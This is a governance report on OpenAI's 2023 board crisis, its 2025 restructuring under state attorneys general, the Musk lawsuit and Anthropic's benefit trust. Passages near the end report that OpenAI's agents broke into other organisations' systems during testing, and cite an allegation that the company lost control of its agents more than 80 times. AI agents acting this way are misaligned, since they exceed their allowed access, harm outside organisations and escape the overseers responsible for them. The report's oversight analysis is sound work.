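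On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. The same day, OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter. They threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft, which had assured the employees of jobs, unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, while Field reports more than 750 within days, as the number grew while the letter circulated. Most reports put the staff at about 770, so nearly everyone signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the board's actions.

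Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president, at first without board seats. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Why the board acted

The new board appointed a committee to look into the dismissal, and the committee hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of its findings. According to the summary, the firm found that the old board's statement had described its reasons accurately, and that the board had dismissed Altman because it lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that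 the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor and Summers, who joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, led the committee. According to live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Shivon Zilis, a former director who is close to Musk, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened. The full report might settle this, but OpenAI has not released it.

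The former directors agree that they no longer trusted Altman. Toner said in December 2023 that the decision was not about AI safety (Fortune, 2023). At the trial, she described a "pattern of behavior" that included Altman's resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

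Some of their examples do concern safety. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, or that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund. He said he did not profit from the fund.

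These accounts are compatible with the law firm's finding. The directors had decided that they couldn't rely on Altman to tell them if a model was dangerous, though they hadn't concluded that any particular model was.

Relations worsened in October 2023, after Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had then lied to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune (2024)). Sutskever also objected to the paper. He said in his deposition that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and that he had at one point supported removing her.

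Sutskever also wrote the board's main evidence, a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the three outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he heard about them. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. One part concerned a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, but under questioning Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the review had taken place. He had not spoken to the lawyer involved or to several other people the memo named. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

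Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she called her concerns "completely management related". Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. Nadella suspected "jealousies" among the people involved.

Several people who worked closely with Altman made much the same complaint and repeated it under oath. This is substantial evidence, though less than it seems, because the memo and part of the directors' case relied on Murati's account. The evidence for the ChatGPT episode is stronger. Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that the whole board had objected to not being told in advance.

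### Why it gave way

After Altman and Brockman left the board, it had four members. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority. They could have kept Shear as chief executive indefinitely, but almost all of the company's employees would have left.

OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, so if the employees moved to Microsoft, it would have both the machines and the people who knew how to use them. Moving carried little risk for the employees because Microsoft had publicly promised to match their pay, while staying was riskier because the crisis could stop a planned sale of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase at a reported valuation of about $86 billion. If it went ahead, someone whose shares had been worth $1 million earlier in the year could hope to sell them for about $3 million.

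It is hard to tell how much this money mattered. In their letter, the employees accused the board of incompetence and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati testified that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board's process "could not be trusted". Sutskever said he had backed Altman's return to save the company and had not worried about his shares. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), the shares were worth about $5 billion two years later.

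The letter's terms also encouraged employees to sign. A job at OpenAI was worth much less if most of the staff were about to leave, so once half had signed, the rest had a reason to sign whatever they thought of Altman. Signers did not commit to leaving if the board gave in. The number of signatures therefore probably overstates how many employees wanted Altman himself back.

Accounts conflict on Altman's part in the campaign against his dismissal. Altman has said he was ready to accept it until others fought it. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi argues that reporting in the *New Yorker* contradicts this. McCauley testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "there's been an evil coup". In texts that Field quotes, Altman offered to "just walk away if that helps", but also told Murati that he and Nadella had turned down an arrangement D'Angelo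 was proposing to the board.

The directors came under personal pressure too. Toner said that a lawyer for OpenAI told her she would breach her fiduciary duties if she didn't resign and the company collapsed. Executives also argued that destroying OpenAI could not be consistent with its mission, and Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it could be.

In principle, she was right. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side hired as an expert witness, testified that directors of a nonprofit owe loyalty to its mission. A board with a mission like OpenAI's might properly close a company that had become dangerous. But if the directors had held out, OpenAI could have collapsed, and Altman and most of his staff would have gone to Microsoft and continued the same work without a nonprofit board above them.

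### Valid power, weak position

The five questions from the start of this report separate the board's legal position from its practical one.

| | On paper | In November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block a decision? | The board | Employees, by threatening to leave together, with Microsoft's help |
| Who could dismiss whom? | The board could dismiss Altman, and only directors could remove directors | Three directors agreed to go |
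| Who could change the rules? | The board | Nobody needed to, because new directors inherited the old powers |
| Who could go to court? | Mainly state attorneys general, on behalf of the charity | Nobody did before the deal |
| Who had the information? | The board could ask for whatever it wanted | Executives, all of whom reported to Altman |

Altman's supporters overrode the board by making its power too damaging to use and by replacing directors, while leaving the nonprofit in control of the company. OpenAI's board chose its own members, so the outgoing directors had to approve their replacements, which gave them some bargaining power. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and D'Angelo stayed on. But Altman and Nadella also discussed who the new directors should be, according to texts shown at the trial.

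Even before the vote, the board's weakest point was its lack of information. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". To learn more, the directors had to rely on two executives who feared the man they were reporting on and who could later withdraw their support, as both did. Toner complained that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had influenced its decision. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that the outcome depended on her.

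### Did the employees correct a mistake?

Many people at OpenAI would say the reversal was a healthy check on a board that had blundered, and considerable evidence supports this view. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. WilmerHale found that the directors had held no full inquiry and had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems, but it nearly caused most of the staff to leave. It seems useful for hundreds of others to be able to object when four people can dismiss a chief executive on partly secondhand evidence.

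But the employees objected to the decision without having seen the evidence for it. In Sah and Stiglitz's model of organisations, a second reviewer is useful because he or she judges the project separately. At OpenAI, almost none of the people who signed the letter had read Sutskever's memo, and the person who had supplied much of its content signed first. The board was largely to blame for how little the employees knew, since it refused to explain itself, but the letter is still weak evidence about whether the directors' complaints were true.

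The employees also demanded that the directors resign before anyone had investigated the decision, and the inquiry that followed answered to the new directors. They could instead have asked for an independent inquiry, with Altman suspended while it ran, and for the directors to accept its findings. That would have allowed a review of the decision without removing the directors, just as a court can overturn a regulator's ruling without dismissing the regulator.

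The board may well have been wrong to dismiss Altman when it did, and the employees may have saved an organisation worth saving. Murati, who wanted him back, testified that the problems with him continued after his return. Whoever was right about him, every later overseer at OpenAI knows that most of the directors who tried to remove him lost their seats.

### Employees as a check on a founder

Employees could also threaten to resign if a founder abandoned a safety promise, as Google's staff did on a smaller scale over the Pentagon's drone project. That would be harder, because a safety test can be loosened gradually, while Altman's dismissal, like the planned Hershey sale, was a single visible act that people could oppose together. OpenAI's employees also had an offer of jobs at Microsoft under Altman, whom they already knew.

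Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, told the court that the new directors seemed to lack "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI broke up her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. It gave their members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, and left. Others who cared about safety left at different times. Their departures did not bring the teams back, and meant that fewer people remained who might have joined a later protest.

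So employees' threat to leave tends to help a popular founder more than the board, and people who want to stay more than those who have already given up. It also helps whoever can keep the shares valuable. Employees are not unreliable in every case, but a founder who expects her staff to restrain her should ask whether they would still do it just before a share sale.

### What the directors could have prepared

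The board could have hired a law firm to investigate before the vote instead of leaving that to its successors. Investigators could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo and put the main allegations to Altman. The directors would then have had either a much stronger case or a reason to stop. They could also have published a summary that gave employees some grounds for trusting them.

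The directors needed a successor who would defend the decision. Murati knew about it in advance but had not committed to explaining it to the staff. The directors could have asked her to do so before they voted, and chosen someone else if she refused. They could also have waited for the share sale to close, or arranged with its backers to complete it under a new chief executive. Nadella testified that a director should have called him first. He might not have agreed with the dismissal, but the board would have learned before the vote that Microsoft was prepared to hire everyone at OpenAI.

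Each of these steps would have made a leak more likely. Sutskever feared that Altman would put an end to the discussions, and Toner thought Altman was already trying to remove her. The dismissal needed all four of the votes in its favor, so one nervous director could have ended the attempt. Those four directors could first have filled some of the empty seats with experienced outsiders, or demanded regular reports from staff other than Altman. Either would have been less dramatic than a dismissal and easier to defend, though Altman might have guessed that they planned to dismiss him.

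Preparation in November could not have given OpenAI its own computers or removed Microsoft's interest in hiring its staff. The founder of the invented lab would have to deal with such problems years earlier. She can't forbid her employees to leave, and if the lab is in California, state law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. But she can buy computing power from several suppliers, preferably ones with no stake in the lab. She can also give her overseers their own lawyers and investigators, and require that any share sale already under way continue if they dismiss her.

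## State attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

When employees and Microsoft forced out most of OpenAI's directors in November 2023, nobody went to court on the nonprofit's behalf. Ten months later, the press reported that Altman planned to remove the company from the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. They let OpenAI restructure, but on terms quite different from what it had proposed.

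### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

Once a donor gives money to a charity, the money is no longer hers. The charity's directors must use it for the charity's purpose, but if they don't, she usually can't sue them unless she attached conditions to the gift or kept some right over it in writing. A founder who has left the board is in much the same position. The people the charity exists to help generally can't sue either, because none of them has a stronger claim than the rest.

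The law gives this job to the state instead. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI has two public enforcers because it registered its nonprofit in Delaware but works mainly in California, where the attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there.

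If the founder of the invented lab gave her voting shares to a charity, the state attorney general would become an enforcer she could neither choose nor dismiss. But attorneys general have many other duties, and those in Delaware and California have to win elections. They may also want something from the company. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general listed OpenAI's promise to stay "right here in California" alongside its promises on safety. That doesn't prove he traded one for the other, but an official who wants a company to stay has a reason not to push it too hard.

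### The plan to end nonprofit control

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024. On 27 December, OpenAI published its plan for a new PBC to run the whole business, while the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would own shares in the company but have no special power over it. OpenAI argued that it needed a conventional company to raise enough capital, and that the company's success would leave the nonprofit well funded.

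In May 2025, OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. Jennings's office attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Elon Musk and a public campaign by former employees and charities, so the two officials may not have been solely responsible. Unlike the campaigners, though, they could ask a court to block the plan on the public's behalf.

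Negotiations continued for almost six months, during which Jennings hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser to analyse the deal. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring after both officials agreed not to object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares the three arrangements.

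| | Before the deal | Plan of December 2024 | Deal of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never | In decisions on safety and security |
| What the nonprofit controls | The whole business | Nothing, beyond its votes as a minority shareholder | Who sits on the company's board, and safety and security decisions |
| Special role in governing AGI | Yes | No | No |
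| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

### What the nonprofit gave up

The new company does not cap investors' returns, so the nonprofit no longer has a right to all returns above a cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Microsoft received 27% of the shares, while employees and other investors together own about 47%.

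Suppose the caps would have let investors and staff take at most *C* in total, and the company eventually pays out *V*. Leaving aside its small direct stake, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C* under the old rules, once *V* had passed *C*. It now receives 0.26*V*. The old arrangement was better for it if

*V* > *C* / 0.74, or about 1.35*C*.

OpenAI has not published all the caps, so outsiders cannot work out the real figure. If the caps had added up to $1 trillion, the nonprofit would do better under the new deal unless the company paid out more than about $1.35 trillion. If it paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would get $780 billion, compared with $2 trillion under the caps. The new deal therefore pays the nonprofit more if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but much less if AGI makes it extremely rich, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

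OpenAI partly made up for this with a warrant, which entitles the nonprofit to extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From the deal's valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make the company worth around $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant provides. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued before the deal that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presented the stake as a strength in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He wrote that as OpenAI succeeded, the nonprofit would have more to spend on its charitable work, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

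Not For Private Gain points out that the warrant also gives the nonprofit a reason to hurry. The nonprofit, which decides whether to hold back a dangerous model, will receive a large bonus if the company grows fast enough before a deadline. The old caps also made the nonprofit richer if OpenAI prospered, but they did not penalise it for taking longer.

The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI technology for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, so that the board could decide not to sell it. Microsoft can now use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach AGI.

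### Shares that choose the directors

The nonprofit controls the company by owning all of its Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell most of its business, issue more Class N shares or weaken their rights. With limited exceptions, it also needs approval to create other shares whose holders can vote on directors.

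Ordinary shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter allows this by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes matched the ownership figures at the time of the deal and the nonprofit opposed a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to support it. Without Microsoft's 27%, the remaining shareholders would fall well short of two-thirds. If new share sales reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15%, the required share of the other votes would fall to 78%. The nonprofit would still choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director they considered too cautious but could not install their own.

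The nonprofit can also give up its Class N shares. The memorandum leaves that decision to the nonprofit's board, but requires at least 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a serious reduction in its own rights. An incomplete notice doesn't count. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the change at the nonprofit's expense. The attorney general cannot veto the change but has at least three weeks to ask a court to stop it, much as Pennsylvania's attorney general did after the Hershey affair became public.

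The memorandum can end only if both OpenAI and the attorney general consent. This prevents OpenAI from ending it alone, but a future attorney general with different priorities could agree to end it.

### A duty to ignore shareholders' money

Directors of an ordinary PBC have to balance the mission against profit. OpenAI's charter makes an exception for safety and security, where its directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. If the invented lab had the same clause, its directors could not weaken the safety test on the grounds that the next model would double the share price.

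They could still weaken it for other reasons. A director might argue, without mentioning money, that the mission requires the lab to stay ahead of less careful rivals. OpenAI's mission, to make AGI benefit all of humanity, is broad enough to support that argument. The rule also depends on what counts as safety and security, which OpenAI has not explained publicly. Not For Private Gain says the rule should explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

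The attorneys general secured OpenAI's promise to publish and follow its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI did not write this commitment into its certificate of incorporation, and it has given little indication of how it would decide when the commitment applies.

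### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that May as a group of four directors, including Altman, who would make recommendations to the full board. Altman left it in September, when the board gave it wider powers. Under the 2025 deal, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit and has what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require new safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

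OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker notes that Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule that decision.

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had struggled to find out what was happening at OpenAI, and the deal addresses this. The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all meetings of its board and committees. He must receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are told about safety and security. This is an improvement, but he still won't see what the executives withhold from the directors.

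Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the SSC. He testified about the two formal requests for delay and added that the committee had held up models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does something. But a short delay does OpenAI little harm, and since neither Kolter nor the company has described the models or the dangers, outsiders can't tell whether the SSC has ever forced the company to give up anything valuable. The lack of resistance he reported could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for much.

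The security incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, exposed a gap in this arrangement. They happened during training and testing, before anyone had asked the SSC to approve a release. The committee also has authority over model development, so it could have demanded tighter controls earlier if it had known they were needed. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has since assigned the SSC to oversee its investigation into the most serious incident. The group wants OpenAI to disclose when it told the committee about earlier warning signs and what the committee did about them.

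### Part-time directors without staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors supervising a company with thousands of employees. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them supervise it. The nonprofit had hired people to give money away but had not appointed a chief executive. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. Taylor replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

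Taylor was answering a question about research, and he was right that the nonprofit doesn't do any. But his answer is an odd description of a body whose most important power is to stop the company from releasing an unsafe model.

The memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The directors could therefore already ask for, say, twenty engineers to check the company's safety tests. Those engineers would still depend on the company for their careers, so it might be better to have the company pay outsiders to do the work.

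### Nine directors on both boards

The nonprofit's directors choose the company's directors, and they have mostly chosen themselves. After the restructuring, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The deal gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least one more nonprofit director was not on the company's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added two banking executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible stock market debut in 2027.

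On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and the SSC. With his appointment, two of the board's eleven directors serve only the nonprofit. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company's first year under the deal, calls this "the bare minimum".

Under this arrangement, nine people would have to decide, as directors of the nonprofit, whether to remove themselves as directors of the company. Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish companies did best when shared directors made up no more than a quarter of the foundation's board, whereas at OpenAI they make up 82%. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the deal offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, but that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

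The memorandum tries to manage the conflict by requiring yearly training for directors who sit on both boards, so that they remember which duties apply when. It also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI business partner, and that another director, Adam D'Angelo, owns part of Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the deal. These ties give several directors their own reasons to want OpenAI to grow, even if they hold none of its shares, though they don't show that anyone has voted badly.

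Like a founder's extra votes, the Class N shares work equally well whatever the people who control them want. If the shared directors turn out to care more about the company than the mission, the shares will mainly protect those directors from investors. In February 2025, when Musk was trying to buy OpenAI, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover.

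### Christiano joins the board

Christiano is an unusual choice for a company preparing to sell shares. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on how to make AI systems do what people intend, then founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises the US government on testing AI models, and in that role he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice" and argued that its governance was stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions.

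In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He asked people not to read his decision as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and wrote that they should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

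His appointment gives the SSC a second member who owes nothing to the company's shareholders and knows enough to question its researchers. The SSC's other members all sit on both boards, and he and Kolter would need four more votes for a majority of the nonprofit's board. He could also resign and explain why. Few other people's resignations would cause OpenAI as much trouble, so the option to leave may give him more influence than his vote does.

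### How well OpenAI has kept its promises

Critics disagree about how serious OpenAI's failings are. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses it of dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams in about two years. *Not For Private Gain* rates OpenAI as compliant on its mission because there have been no public changes to it since the deal. Both can be right because OpenAI could rewrite its public mission statement without amending the purpose in its legal documents. *Not For Private Gain* lists more entries as "presumed compliant" than as proven breaches, largely because much of the evidence is private. For example, the contract that gives the SSC its approval right has not been published.

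The company's annual report on its progress towards the mission could fill some of these gaps. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked that the report explain how directors handle their two sets of duties, whether the nonprofit has its own lawyers and which directors count as independent. OpenAI decides what goes into the report, but an attorney general can follow up on anything it leaves out. The memorandum entitles Bonta's office to meet senior company executives every quarter and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year.

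Other complaints concern state law rather than the deal. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking for a stronger law with independent audits and shutdown controls. Its critics replied that it could adopt these measures without waiting for a law.

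OpenAI's plan to list on the stock market could weaken the nonprofit's position under the deal. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported the first filing in June. The memorandum doesn't forbid a listing, and the nonprofit keeps its powers as long as it keeps its Class N shares. But investors may press it to give up some of those powers, and issuing new shares would shrink its 26% stake. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will survive a listing.

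### California sues OpenAI

By November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta had sued OpenAI over the summer's security incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without proper oversight, used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation by withholding details of other incidents, and that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. If Bonta is right about the withheld details, the promise of regular meetings and timely information did not get him the information he needed about the incidents, even after he issued subpoenas.

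The attorney general sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally. These laws let him challenge OpenAI's conduct without proving that its directors put money ahead of the mission. He sued both the company and the Foundation, which now has to answer for conduct it was supposed to oversee. Suing the Foundation is awkward for him because he also has a duty to protect its charitable assets, and any penalty it paid would come out of them.

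The lawsuit shows that a regulator who has agreed not to object to a company's structure can still act against its behaviour, but it came after the harm. Bonta had the most influence over OpenAI's governance in 2025, when the company needed him not to oppose a single large transaction.

### Musk tries to enforce the mission himself

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, claiming they had abandoned the mission and enriched themselves. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

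On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the verdict at once and found "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal, but according to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal might be hard to win.

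The law gave Musk three years to bring his claim, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began, according to the Daily Journal. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on profits. The jury found that he had known enough to bring his claim more than three years before he sued.

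Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk had any right to enforce it. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that his donations were unconditional, so there was no charitable trust for him to defend. They also called the lawsuit an attack on a competitor, since he had launched xAI the year before. He may well have wanted both to protect the mission and to hurt OpenAI. Few people can afford such a case, and those who can are quite likely to be rivals.

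The time limit is a particular problem when an institution drifts slowly. A donor will struggle to show that the first small departure from the mission matters, but by the time the pattern is obvious, the period for suing may have begun years ago. California's Government Code gives its attorney general ten years to bring such claims. The founder of the hypothetical lab could help later donors by writing an explicit right to sue into the terms of their gifts and requiring the lab to notify them of any change to its safety test, so that they at least know when the period begins.

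Musk's lawsuit put OpenAI's directors under oath in public, which the attorneys general had not done. It produced Kolter's account of the delayed models and Taylor's description of the nonprofit. As of September 2026, nothing about the attorneys general's regular meetings with OpenAI was public.

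## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust up to the share sale

State attorneys general could bargain over the future of OpenAI's nonprofit on the public's behalf because it is a charity. No public official has that role for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is a purpose trust. The trust holds a special class of Anthropic's shares that lets it elect and remove most of the company's directors. For three years Anthropic did not publish the agreement that governs the trust, so outsiders had to work out from other documents how much power the trust really had.

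### The design of 2023

The idea for the trust goes back to 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A, an early round of investment. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic and its lawyers used the time to look for weaknesses in the plan. When its Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T shares, which it issued only to the trust.

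In its announcement that year, Anthropic argued that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, dismiss or sue the directors. Customers and workers can bargain with the company, but the public has no contract with it and can't charge it for the risks it creates. The trust would be a stockholder with nothing to gain from a higher share price, and it would elect most of the directors. Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene in extreme cases rather than in everyday business, for example to make sure that executives tested a model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

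The trust has seats for five trustees, who may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected new members since then. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, explain that trustees serve one-year terms so that they re-evaluate one another often. Short terms also let a majority drop a colleague who keeps objecting. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, whom they supervise, and consider their views, but the directors and chief executive cannot veto an appointment.

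The trust has the same purpose as the company. Trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic strikes the balance the law requires of a public benefit corporation. The benefit named in its charter is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has reworded that benefit once; the 2021 charter described it as humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026). The trustees therefore have to consider profit as well as safety. If they elected directors determined to stop a profitable model, a stockholder could argue that the trustees had neglected the balance. This argument could reach a court, because large, long-term stockholders are among the few who can enforce the trust.

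### How stockholders could override it

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wrote that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change it:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree. This route closed once the trustees could elect most of the directors, presumably because they could otherwise have rewritten the trust with people they had appointed.
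- A supermajority of stockholders agrees, without the trustees. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe", and it is the provision that Fried and Reiter call a kill switch.

In May 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the third route. The blog's author, Zach Stein-Perlman, noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how large the supermajority had to be. If a few investors could reach it, the trustees might not dare to do anything those investors disliked, even if the investors never used their power. He thought Amazon and Google might own enough shares, and he suspected Anthropic was keeping the details secret because they would look bad. He accepted that someone might need to intervene if the trust collapsed or abused its position, and he did not argue that it should be as strong as possible.

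A month later he obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and published the figures in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could change the charter's provisions on the trust by meeting either of two tests, both of which became stricter in November 2025. The first requires the consent of three separate groups. Two of these are defined by preferred shares because investors in private companies usually hold that kind.

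| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1: founders' voting shares | More than half | 75% |
| Test 1: Series A shares | More than half | Half |
| Test 1: other preferred shares with votes | More than half | 75% |
| Test 2: all votes together, leaving out the trust's | 75% | 85% |

Anthropic had written that the required majorities would grow as the trust's power phased in. In the charter, they rose once, a year after the trust gained its full power. AI Lab Watch called the company's description "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter's figures, though the description may have referred to the trust agreement.

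The figures answered much of the critique. Amazon and Google held no voting shares, and the other investors could not reach the threshold of 85% of the votes without the founders as long as the founders held more than 15%. In the comments under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he now tentatively found the threshold "super reasonable". He had also worried that investors could undermine the trust by using their right to enforce it. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that such a right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. This somewhat reassured him, though he had not verified it.

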